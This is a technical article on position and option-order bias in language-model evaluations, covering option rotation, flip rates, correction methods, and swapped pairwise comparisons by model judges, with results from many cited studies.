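Evaluators usually ask each question once per rotation of its options, so a four-option question becomes four prompts, and the correct answer appears once in each position and with each letter. They record the text the model chose as well as the letter.

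In one example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee asked Phi-3-mini, a small open model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answered A in all four rotations, so it was right in the original order and wrong in the other three. A test that used only the original order would have given it full credit.

From the answers to all the rotations, the evaluator can calculate:

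- accuracy, averaged over the rotations
- the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the chosen text changes in at least one rotation
- accuracy for each position of the correct answer, and the range from the lowest to the highest
- the share of all answers that went to each letter, and how far these shares are from an even split

Comparing accuracy across answer positions in a single published order is not enough to show position bias, because each position holds the correct answers to different questions. Hanna and Feng (2026) demonstrate the problem in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, which tested four small models on 1,140 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. One of their methods showed the model a single option at a time and asked for a score from 0 to 100, so there were no positions to favour. GPT-4.1 mini still did worse on questions whose published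 answer was D (77.4%) than on the others (83.5–86.6%). The correct answer to 41 questions was an option such as "all of the above", which a model can't judge in isolation, and in 37 of them that option was D. Without these questions, accuracy at D rose to 82.6%.

Rotation solves this problem because every question contributes to every position. However, "all of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list, so it's best to reword such options or analyse those questions separately.

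Four rotations cover only four of the 24 possible orders. When Ok and colleagues ran all 24 on a subset of their data, the average flip rate rose from 37.7% to 47.2%, but the ranking of models and benchmarks by flip rate hardly changed. Flip rates are therefore comparable between models tested on the same set of orders, but not between studies that used different numbers of orders.

### The flip rate and the positional skew

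Many studies summarise option bias with one number, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of choices around an even split. Ok and colleagues prove that this number is the product of two other quantities.

Call a question stable if the model chooses the same text in every rotation. That text occupies each position once, so the model gives each letter once. A stable question with four options therefore adds exactly a quarter of its answers to each letter, whether the answer is right or wrong. Any unevenness must come from the flipping questions. With K options:

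share of all answers at a position = (1 − flip rate) × 1/K + flip rate × share of flipping questions' answers at that position

Subtracting the even share, 1/K, from both sides gives:

share of all answers − 1/K = flip rate × (share of flipping questions' answers − 1/K)

This holds at every position, so it also holds for the standard deviation across positions:

spread of letter choices = flip rate × positional skew

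The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among the flipping questions alone. The table shows two invented models with the same spread. In both, the bias favours A and the other three letters have equal shares.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Positional skew | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Share of A on flipping questions | 34% | 77% |
| Share of A on all questions | 30% | 30% |
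| Spread of letter choices | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The two models give each letter equally often, but changing the option order changes the first model's answer on 60% of the questions and the second's on only 10%. The spread across letters can be zero even when the order changes every answer, if the changed answers are divided evenly among the letters.

Accuracy splits similarly. When the correct answer is at a given position, accuracy is the share of questions the model always gets right, plus the flip rate times its accuracy on flipping questions at that position. The range of accuracy across positions therefore also depends on both the flip rate and how much accuracy on flipping questions varies by position.

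These identities are arithmetic, so they hold whatever causes the flips, but only when every option appears equally often in every position. When Ok and colleagues drew four orders at random instead, the product typically differed from the actual spread by about a sixth. They also give a correction for unbalanced designs that does not require knowing the right answers.

### What the two numbers depend on

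Ok and colleagues measured the flip rate and the positional skew on 41 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and 12 benchmarks, though not every model took every benchmark. They took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, without any written reasoning. The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The positional skew had a correlation of only −0.33 with accuracy.

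Some of the link between flips and accuracy is unavoidable. A model cannot be right in every rotation of a question on which its answer changes, so each flipping question produces at least one wrong answer in K. Hence:

flip rate ≤ K × (1 − accuracy)

With four options, this limit has no effect when accuracy is 75% or lower, because it then allows every question to flip. The correlation in that range was still −0.88, so the limit isn't the whole explanation.

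Flips were also concentrated on questions where the two most probable letters had similar probabilities, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had suspected. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between those two probabilities in the original order. In a random pair of one flipping and one stable question, the flipping one had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The figure was still 76% among questions that a model got wrong in every rotation, so the gap does not just measure whether the model knows the answer.

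The positional skew, in contrast, reflects a preference for particular letters. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's preference on 5% of the questions and compared it with the answers that flipped on the rest. On four-option benchmarks, the two closely matched, with a median cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Shuffling the letters of the estimated preference reduced the similarity to about zero.

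### Correcting for letters and combining orders

One of the two main ways to reduce option bias is prior correction, which Zheng and colleagues introduced as PriDe. It estimates the model's bias toward each letter and divides each letter's probability by that estimate. In the radiator example, suppose the estimated bias for Phi-3-mini is 0.34 for A and 0.22 for each of the other letters. When heat was second or third, the model gave it a probability of 0.44 and gave A 0.56. The corrected scores are 2.0 for heat and 1.6 for A, so the answer is now right. When heat was fourth, the probabilities were 0.32 for heat and 0.68 for A. The corrected scores are 1.5 and 2.0, so the answer is still wrong. The correction moves some answers away from A, but the model's answer still depends on the order of the options.

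Dividing by a single estimate of the letter preference assumes that the preference is additive on a logarithmic scale and the same for every question. If this were true and the estimate were perfect, the correction would remove every flip except those caused by ties. In practice it removes hardly any, which suggests that the preference varies between questions or orders, although Ok and colleagues did not distinguish this explanation from errors in the estimate.

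Order aggregation combines a model's answers to the same question with its options in several orders. Ok and colleagues tested a version that shows each list forwards and backwards, multiplies each option's two probabilities and chooses the option with the largest product. Reversing a four-option list swaps the options at A and D and those at B and C. A preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels, because each option gains in one order what it loses in the other, but a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains, because an option at A or D has the same advantage in both orders.

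The table shows average results for benchmarks with at least three options. The first two columns are calculated from average changes in the logarithms, and the last two give changes in percentage points.

| Method | Flip rate | Positional skew | Range of accuracy by position | Accuracy | Questions with the same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 points | – | – |
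| Prior correction | no change | −32% | 9.6 points | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Forward and reversed order | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| Both | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | +2.9 | +6.6 |

The first two methods do about equally well on the range of accuracy, but they differ in their effect on model rankings. Without any correction, 15.4% of model pairs changed rank on a benchmark depending on the rotation. Prior correction left this figure unchanged, and aggregation reduced it to 10.6%.

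Aggregation also gave many questions a consistent but wrong answer. If a model chooses the correct option in one order and the same wrong option in the other three, a majority vote over the four orders always returns the wrong option. The answer no longer changes with the order, but accuracy on that question falls from 25% to zero. When Ok and colleagues multiplied probabilities, about 39% of the questions that stopped flipping ended on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that option more often than any other. About two in five had been wrong in every rotation, so aggregation only replaced several wrong answers with one.

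A low flip rate after aggregation is therefore not evidence that the answers are right, and a fixed vote has a flip rate of zero by construction. In an extreme case from Hanna and Feng, models answered without seeing the options, and a program then chose the option with the most similar text. The order could not affect the match, so no answers flipped, but GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU fell from 81.8% to 46.7%.

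Other ways of reading the answer can also change the amount of bias. Earlier work that Khan and colleagues cite found that when the most probable first letter disagreed with the answer the model wrote out, the written answer was more robust to reordering. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) measured position bias when models sort texts into ordered categories. None of the corrections it tested eliminated the bias, and settings that worked well in one case did not reliably work in others.

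### How a high score hides the effect

The limit on flips also explains why order effects are hard to find in strong models. At 97% accuracy with four options, at most 12% of questions can flip. If 2% do, even a strong positional skew of 0.30 produces a spread of only 0.006, so the favoured letter's share is about 26% instead of 25%.

In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) looked for the range of accuracy in which position bias can be detected. Tamba tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 on questions from five MMLU subjects, with the options in every possible order, using 24,000 calls at a temperature of 0. Tamba published a fingerprint of the predictions before seeing half of the data, so that nobody could change them afterwards.

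A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with the counts expected by chance, detected position bias only when a model's basic accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Within this band, weaker models did steadily worse as the correct answer moved from A to D, while others in a narrow range of ability did worse mainly when it was at D. All leading models score above the band on standard MMLU, so Tamba argues that a null result there means "not measurable, not unbiased".

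The upper limit may partly result from the choice of statistical test. An ordinary chi-squared test treats every answer as independent, but in this design the model answers the same question in every option order. Stable questions contribute the same answers for every position, so the real noise is smaller than the test assumes. A test that resampled whole questions could detect smaller effects near the ceiling, but it still couldn't show how the model would behave on questions that are difficult for it.

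A null result is more informative when the evaluator can rule out large effects. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a margin set in advance. Shuffling the options changed the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by less than two percentage points in every section of the law school test. This is good evidence that option order has little effect on their scores. But the leading models changed their answers on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions, and comparing scores does not explain why.

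Harder benchmarks leave more room for option order to affect scores. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options, *ABCD* (2026) found that many models scored highest with the options in their original order, including models that had relied on position in the synthetic test NonsenseQA. The paper interprets this as reliance on position, but the models may also have seen the published questions during training, in which case any new order would lower their scores. Evaluators can keep this effect out of their estimate of position bias by comparing several new orders with each other.

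### Model size, reasoning and language

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on about 14,000 MMLU questions. They put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, then C, then D, and compared the four accuracies. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for six of the models. In the "five examples" columns, the prompt first showed the model five questions with answers.

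| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. The smallest model clearly fits this pattern, but the pattern among the others is weak. When answering directly, DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion parameters) had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B (8 billion). Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more consistently. Without examples, it reduced the gap for most models, though it left GPT-5.2's unchanged and increased DeepSeek-V3.2's. Adding examples helped in some cases and hurt in others. When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered directly, examples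 widened its gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points. GPT-5.2 had its largest gap when it was given examples and asked to reason step by step.

The gaps were often larger in other languages. The next table shows results for step-by-step reasoning without examples.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic | Average without English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
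| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 29.5 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 6.6 | 12.8 | 6.6 | 10.7 | 9.2 |

Outside English, Li and colleagues used 1,425 questions per position, so a gap of about two points could arise by chance, but the gaps of 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 for Qwen3-32B in Arabic are too large for that. The effect of position depends on the combination of model and language, which an average hides. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B have the same average gap of 9.2 points, but most of GPT-5.2's comes from Chinese. Li and colleagues do not explain these outliers. They scored answers by an exact match with the correct letter, so some of the apparent errors might be answers in an unexpected format, which would be worth checking.

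The effect of position also depends on the task. In the multiple-choice tests, models generally did best when the correct answer came first. When Li and colleagues put the answer in one of 20 documents, most models did better if that document was near the beginning or the end.

### Equal accuracy with changing answers

Li and colleagues also describe models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer as "nearly immune" to position bias. Their evidence for this is limited, because they switched on the reasoning mode of only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of just 1.5 points even without it. They also compared only accuracies, which can be equal across positions even when many answers depend on the order.

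Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model always gets 60 of them right. It gets another 10 right only when the correct answer is at A, 10 only when it is at B, 10 only when it is at C and 10 only when it is at D. Accuracy is 70% at every position, so the accuracy gap between positions is zero, even though moving the correct answer changes whether the model gets 40 of the questions right.

Hanna and Feng found something close to this in real models. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on 22.5% of their MMLU questions, although the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions was only 0.42 percentage points. Asking Llama 3.1 8B for reasoning reduced that standard deviation from 5.56 to 0.81 points, but the share of questions on which it changed its answer (the flip rate) only fell from 54.7% to 53.3%. For GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning reduced the flip rate from 20.3% to about 13%. Some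 of these flips may be unrelated to order, because Hanna and Feng used commercial services, which can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0.

Ok and colleagues checked for this by asking three of OpenAI's models the same MMLU questions twice with the options in the same order. The table compares how often two answers differed when the order changed and when it stayed the same.

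| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Two calls, same order | Two calls, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which reordering the options clearly changed more answers than repeating the question. Most of GPT-5.6 Terra's 11.6% flip rate could be ordinary randomness rather than sensitivity to order.

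*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of recent models. It used 1,700 graduate-level and legal questions with 4 to 32 options, hard enough to keep the models well below a perfect score. Six general-purpose models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, answered each question with its options in eight orders, and also eight times in the original order. All six used a low reasoning setting. Each option kept its identifier when it moved, so a change in answers could not result from an option having a new identifier.

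Many answers changed between option orders, although accuracy varied by only 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points, a range that alone would support the claim of near immunity. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, GPT-6.1 Sol went from right to wrong on 56 of 1,700 questions, from wrong to right on 62, and from one wrong option to another on 52, for a net gain of six correct answers. Much of this change is random, since GPT-6.1 Sol also gave more than one answer on 18% of the questions when they were repeated in the same order. Across the six models, the share of questions with changing answers was only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points higher with reordering than with repetition.

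That difference can understate the effect of order, because repeated calls already reveal almost every uncertain answer. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either of two options. Eight identical calls will produce both answers more than 99% of the time. If the probability of choosing one option were 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, eight calls split between the two orders would also almost always produce both answers, so the count would barely rise. Comparing pairs of calls shows the effect more clearly. Two calls disagree 50% of the time without an order effect, and 82% of the time when each call uses a different order.

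Song and colleagues also tested twelve systems that other developers built to imitate Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities directly to the options it receives. These systems' answers are much less random. When sent the same request eight times, they gave the same answer every time on 91.9% to 100% of the questions. Their accuracy varied by no more than 2.2 points between orders. Yet 23.2% to 64.2% of their initially correct answers became wrong in at least one other order, compared with at most 1.3% when the order stayed the same. Randomness can't explain a difference that large, so order can strongly affect individual answers even when accuracy barely changes.

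For the general-purpose models, option order seems to add little to the existing variation. It is still unclear whether longer reasoning removes the remaining effect, because Song and colleagues used low reasoning settings and Li and colleagues did not count changes on individual questions. Running each order several times on difficult questions, with reasoning on and off, would show whether order affects how often a model gives each answer.

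## Swapped comparisons when a model is the judge

Many evaluations have no answer key because the task is to write an essay, a summary or advice. Evaluators often show a language model two responses to the same task and ask which is better. Developers use these judges to rank systems and choose training data. Because one response has to come first, careful evaluators ask about each pair twice, once in each order. If the judge picks the same response both times, that response wins. If the verdicts differ, the evaluator either averages them, which gives each response half a win, or records a tie.

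The two rules produce the same win rate when the judge must pick a winner and a tie counts as half a win. They can differ when the judge can also call a tie. A win in one order and a tie in the other is worth 0.75 under averaging but usually 0.5 under the tie rule, which requires both verdicts to agree.

### What the half win assumes

Suppose a judge compares a new system with an old one on 100 pairs of responses. On 60 pairs, one response is clearly better, and the judge picks it in both orders. The new system wins 48 of these. The other 40 pairs are close, and the judge always picks whichever response comes first. Averaging over the two orders gives the new system 20 of the 40, for a win rate of 68%.

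Now suppose careful readers agree with the judge on the 60 clear pairs and favour the new system on 30 of the 40 close ones. The win rate should be 78%. If they favour it on only 10, it should be 58%. The judge's verdicts are the same in both cases, and they are compatible with any win rate from 48% to 88%. The average is simply the middle of that range:

win rate = share of consistent wins + flip rate × system's share of the flipped pairs

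Averaging sets the last term to one half. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it does not show which response is better.

The resulting error is often smaller than 10 points. Suppose differences in quality follow a bell curve whose mean is half a standard deviation in the new system's favour. Readers who notice every difference would prefer the new system in 69% of pairs. A judge that picks by position whenever the difference is below half a standard deviation would flip on 34% of pairs, and the new system's averaged win rate would be 67%. If the judge needed a difference of a full standard deviation, it would flip on 62% of pairs and the averaged win rate would be 62%. A 10-point error at a flip rate of 40% requires one system to be better in a large majority of the close pairs, which could happen if it had a small advantage that the judge barely noticed.

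Averaging also makes it hard to compare results from different judges. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) used four judges to evaluate the same trained models. They note that a judge that settles fewer comparisons pulls every win rate toward 50%, so they compare win rates only within each judge.

### Evidence that position matters most for close pairs

Even a constant position bias changes a judge's uncertain verdicts more often than its confident ones. Verdicts that flip when the order is swapped will therefore be more common among close pairs, and this pattern alone doesn't show that the bias varies. Stronger evidence would be a bias that favors the first position for some kinds of pairs and the second for others.

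Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on 22 tasks in *Judging the Judges*. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, the judges chose the same response in both orders on 57% to 82% of pairs. Randomness explains little of the inconsistency between orders for the best judges. When Shi and colleagues repeated the same prompts three times, the most common verdict made up over 95% of the answers from judges such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

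The judges were more consistent when one system was much better than the other, but this result is partly circular. Shi and colleagues measured the quality difference by how far a system's win rate was from 50%, and they calculated the win rate from the same verdicts, counting each flip as half a win. If a judge is consistent on only 57% of pairs, the win rate has to fall between 21.5% and 78.5%, however different the systems are. Their comparison of judges is less circular, and it showed that the pairs on which judges disagreed tended to be the ones on which most judges showed position bias.

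The direction of the bias varied with the task. On a scale from −1 (always the first response) to +1 (always the second), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 0.30 on MT-Bench and −0.05 on DevBench. However, the judges could call a tie only on DevBench, so the answer format may also have contributed to the difference.

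Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino varied uncertainty directly in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025). They gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with two possible answers. In the easiest version, the prompt included a passage containing the correct answer. They then removed the passage, and finally replaced both answers with irrelevant ones. They also tested the models on 14,346 pairs of longer answers that people had rated and 807 pairs of Reddit replies, where one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind.

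The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the designated answer when that answer came first than when it came second. The designated answer is the correct or better one, except in the third column, where neither answer is right.

| Model | With passage | No passage | Irrelevant answers | Rated answers | Reddit replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9 | +37 | +54 | +47 | −35 |
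| Gemma 3 12B | +1 | +3 | −18 | +17 | −52 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2 | +15 | +35 | +30 | −49 |
| Gemini 2 | +2 | −7 | −27 | −5 | −30 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1 | −12 | +42 | +28 | −64 |

The average absolute gap grows from 3 points to 15 and then 35 over the first three columns. Some of this growth may come from invalid answers. With no passage, for example, Llama gave 2,026 invalid answers when the correct answer came second and 507 when it came first.

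A constant bias toward one position could explain why the gaps grow, but not why they change direction. Phi-4 favored the second answer when the passage was missing and the first when both answers were irrelevant. On the Reddit replies, every model favored the second. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from online discussions that a stronger argument often follows a weaker one. The prompts also differed between datasets, so their wording could be part of the cause. In either case, a position effect measured on factual questions would be the wrong correction for judgments of arguments.

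### Flip rates in recent judges

Newer models still have substantial flip rates, which depend heavily on the pairs being judged. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one response is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. When the order was swapped, Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs, and four successive MiniMax models did so on 11.7% to 14.7%. The newest of the four, MiniMax-M2.7, had the 14.7% rate. More accurate judges flipped less (a correlation of −0.957), although part of this relationship is arithmetic, as it was in the multiple-choice tests.

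A benchmark that @LechMazur (2026) released in April uses much closer pairs, each made up of two lightly edited versions of the same story. Among pairs where the judge made a choice in both orders, the median model changed its choice when the order was swapped on 45%, and GPT-5.4 did so on 66%. A judge choosing at random would change its choice on 50%, so the median alone could reflect indecision as much as position bias. But the models chose the first story 63% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. They also rated a story an average of 0.26 points higher when it came first, on a scale from 1 to 7.

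Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate of the judges, at 20% of pairs, but it gave usable choices on only 55%. A judge that gives no usable choice on difficult pairs can look more consistent than one that chooses on every pair, so evaluators should report both the flip rate and the share of usable choices.

### When a disagreement becomes a tie

The tie rule can make a judge look better or worse depending on whether the reference answers include ties. Soumik (2026) applied the rule to five judges on 400 MT-Bench pairs and 200 LLMBar pairs in *Judging the Judges*, a separate study from the one by Shi and colleagues with the same title. People had called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while every LLMBar pair has one response that is better than the other.

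| Judge | MT-Bench ties, one order | MT-Bench ties, both orders | MT-Bench agreement, one order | MT-Bench agreement, both orders | LLMBar agreement, one order | LLMBar agreement, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 14% | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24% | 33% | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 21% | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
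| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 17% | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 13% | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

On MT-Bench, combining the two verdicts raised every judge's agreement with people, though only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant. Four of the judges called far fewer ties than people did, so adding ties could raise agreement. On LLMBar, agreement fell for every judge. Apart from random variation between calls, it could not have risen, because a tie is always wrong there and the combined verdict is right only when both separate verdicts are right.

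Soumik therefore advises against swapping on tests like LLMBar. That is sensible if the evaluator needs a winner for every pair and has no other way to settle disagreements. But GPT-4o's drop of 11 points suggests that it judged about one pair in nine correctly only in the original order. The original score of 73.4% counts those order-dependent verdicts as successes.

A better prompt can reduce the number of disagreements. When Soumik asked Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step and score five criteria before giving its verdict, the tie rule produced ties on 12% of MT-Bench pairs instead of 33%, and agreement with people rose to 69.5%.

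### Splitting a graded verdict

A graded verdict contains more information than a choice between two responses. Gondara and colleagues asked judges to choose from five verdicts, coded from +2 ("A much better") through 0 (a tie) to −2 ("B much better"), where A is the response shown first. If position adds a fixed amount in favor of the first response, moving a response X from first to second place reverses the sign of the preference for X but not the sign of the bias. Half the difference between the two verdicts then gives the preference, and half their sum gives the position bias, as with forward and reversed items.

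Gondara and colleagues applied it to 500 responses per judge, each compared in both orders with a reference response of above-average quality. They also had each judge compare the reference response with itself 4,000 times, which tests for position bias without assuming that the bias is additive.

| Judge | Mean preference | Position bias | Ties when comparing a response with itself | Correlation of preference with GPT-4's ratings |
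|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.52 | −0.33 | 95.8% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.16 | −0.33 | 99.6% | 0.37 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.07 | +0.89 | 42.3% | 0.10 |

DeepSeek and Qwen leaned toward the second response, and Nemotron leaned strongly toward the first. Nemotron's preferences were also only weakly related to GPT-4's quality ratings. In a separate tournament, Gondara and colleagues ran each comparison once, always showing the earlier-listed response first. With four responses, Nemotron's winner was the first one listed in 67.5% of cases, and DeepSeek's was the last one listed in 44.6%. Without a position effect, both figures would be about 25%.

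Nemotron's average verdict on identical responses was +0.92, close to its estimated bias of +0.89. The other two judges fit the additive model less well. They rated almost all pairs of identical responses as ties, but tended to favour the second response when the texts differed. They may have detected that the texts were the same, or their bias may have been too weak to move a tie to the next of the five possible verdicts.

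Identical responses are a poor test of position bias on real pairs. Soumik found a bias of at most 0.04 on identical responses, on a scale from −1 to 1, and called position bias negligible. But on real pairs, counting verdicts that changed with the order as ties raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21%.

### How the end of the scale distorts the split

Gondara and colleagues warn that the additive calculation can fail near the ends of the scale. Suppose a judge has a preference of +2 for X and a position bias of +1. When X is first, the two add up to +3, but the scale stops at +2. When X is second, the verdict is −2 + 1 = −1. The formulas then give a preference of 1.5 and a bias of 0.5, both too small.

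The table applies the same bias of +1 to pairs with different preferences. The last preference is stronger than the scale can express.

| True preference | Verdict, X first | Verdict, X second | Estimated preference | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | +2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | +2 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | +2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The estimated bias shrinks to zero as the preference grows, even though the actual bias never changes. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that the judge's bias depends on how close the pair is. One check is to look only at pairs where neither verdict is at an end of the scale, since those verdicts can't have been cut off. If the estimated bias still varies with the preference among those pairs, the end of the scale is not the cause. A scale with more levels would help only if the judge used them. When Gondara and colleagues asked for scores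 from 0 to 100, the judges chose multiples of five 75% to almost 100% of the time.

### Estimating one position effect for each judge

Zhang and colleagues' BayesJudge method combines verdicts from people and models. It works in log-odds to avoid the end of the probability scale. Each judge has a single position effect, which applies equally to every pair and so cancels when the log-odds from the two orders are averaged. An effect of 1 moves the log-odds by 2 toward the first response. Most judges report only a verdict, so the method pools evidence from many swapped pairs. In a simulation with 1,000 pairs, it estimated an effect of 0.01 for a judge designed to be unbiased and 1.40 for one designed to favour the first response. But the simulated judges followed the method's assumptions, so the simulation does not show whether real judges do.

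Under these assumptions, a flipped pair carries no information about which response is better. A judge is as likely to pick the first response in both orders if it prefers X as if it prefers Y equally strongly. Estimating the position effect precisely therefore cannot settle the 40 close pairs in the opening example. BayesJudge also includes human verdicts when they are available, and these can settle such pairs.

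The method also gives each pair a measure of uncertainty, which an evaluator could use to decide which pairs people should read. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs of summaries, with eight human raters and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.40 with disagreement among the raters. Some correlation is expected because the raters' verdicts are also inputs to the model. Average disagreement was 0.42 in the least uncertain fifth of pairs and between 0.70 and 0.84 in the other four fifths, so the measure was best at finding the easy pairs.

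Assuming a single effect per judge is reasonable for a uniform set of tasks, and Zhang and colleagues recommend using the method on such sets. The assumption would fit badly if the set mixed factual questions with the Reddit arguments that reversed the bias.

### Instructions and labels

In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* (2025), James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project tested whether telling a judge model to avoid position bias reduces it. He found that eight models chose the second of two responses about 61% of the time overall. When the responses were labeled (A) and (B), the instruction raised the share of second choices by more than five percentage points. It had different effects with other labels. Abstract labels such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by four to seven points but often did not remove it.

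The effect of the instruction depended on the labels. An evaluator who tested it with one set of labels, or averaged over several, could adopt an instruction that worsens the bias in the prompt the judge will actually receive. The safest approach is to test that exact prompt in both orders, with and without the instruction.

### Formatting and length

Swapping also matters when the evaluator is studying another bias. Soumik tested whether judges prefer markdown responses, with headings and lists, to plain prose with the same content. In the original 50 pairs, the formatted version always came first, so a judge that favoured the first response would have seemed to favour formatting. Soumik later added the same 50 pairs in the opposite order and averaged the results from both orders, which cancels an additive position bias.

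On a scale from −1 to 1, the averaged preference for formatting was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. These averages hide large differences between topics. Claude chose the formatted version every time in mathematics but had no overall preference in creative writing. GPT-4o's small average combined a preference for formatting in factual questions (+0.40) with a preference for plain prose in creative writing (−0.45). Publishing results separately for each order would also show whether formatting matters more when the formatted response comes first.

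The pairs that tested for length preference had a milder version of the same problem. The longer response came first in 34 of 50 pairs, so 36% of any additive position bias would be included in the length score. Soumik corrected an earlier analysis that had treated the first response as the longer one, but scoring by actual length does not balance the positions.

### The order of scores in a rubric

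Position can affect a judge even when it grades one response at a time, because the judge chooses from a rubric, a list of possible scores with descriptions. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, six judges used a five-point rubric with the scores listed in balanced orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On the two datasets with human ratings, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 26% to 28% of the time, while Gemma-3-27B chose the last 29% to 31% of the time and the first 12% to 14%.

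Changing the order of the rubric changed which response ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts. This matters to a developer who generates several responses and keeps only the best, even if the scores correlate about equally well with human ratings under either order. When the judge scored several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. Swapping the two responses in a pairwise comparison would not remove either effect, so an evaluator who uses a rubric there also has to vary its order.

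Perfect balance does not seem necessary. In 10 of 12 comparisons, ten random orders and ten balanced ones gave grades that matched human ratings about equally well. For the judges that benefited from varying the order, using three orders produced about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

### Averaging, excluding or asking a person

The table applies the possible rules for disagreements to the opening example, where careful readers favour the new system on 30 of the 40 close pairs.

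| Rule for the 40 flipped pairs | Win rate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average the verdicts, or count a tie as half a win | 68% | The new system deserves half of them |
| Exclude them | 80% | It deserves the same share as on the clear pairs |
| Send them to careful readers | 78% | The readers can tell which response is better |

Excluding the pairs comes closest to the readers' figure, but only because the new system happens to do about as well on the close pairs as on the clear ones. If readers had favoured it on 10 of the 40 excluded pairs, the correct figure would be 58%, and exclusion would still give 80%. Exclusion is reasonable if the claim is only about clear cases and the evaluator reports how many pairs were excluded.

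Averaging is a better default when the evaluator needs a single win rate and cannot ask people. If the consistent verdicts are right, the averaged win rate is off by at most half the flip rate. The evaluator should also report the range, here 48% to 88%. Keeping ties as a separate category shows where the judge failed to decide, but it does not help a developer who needs one response for training and must choose between tied responses at random.

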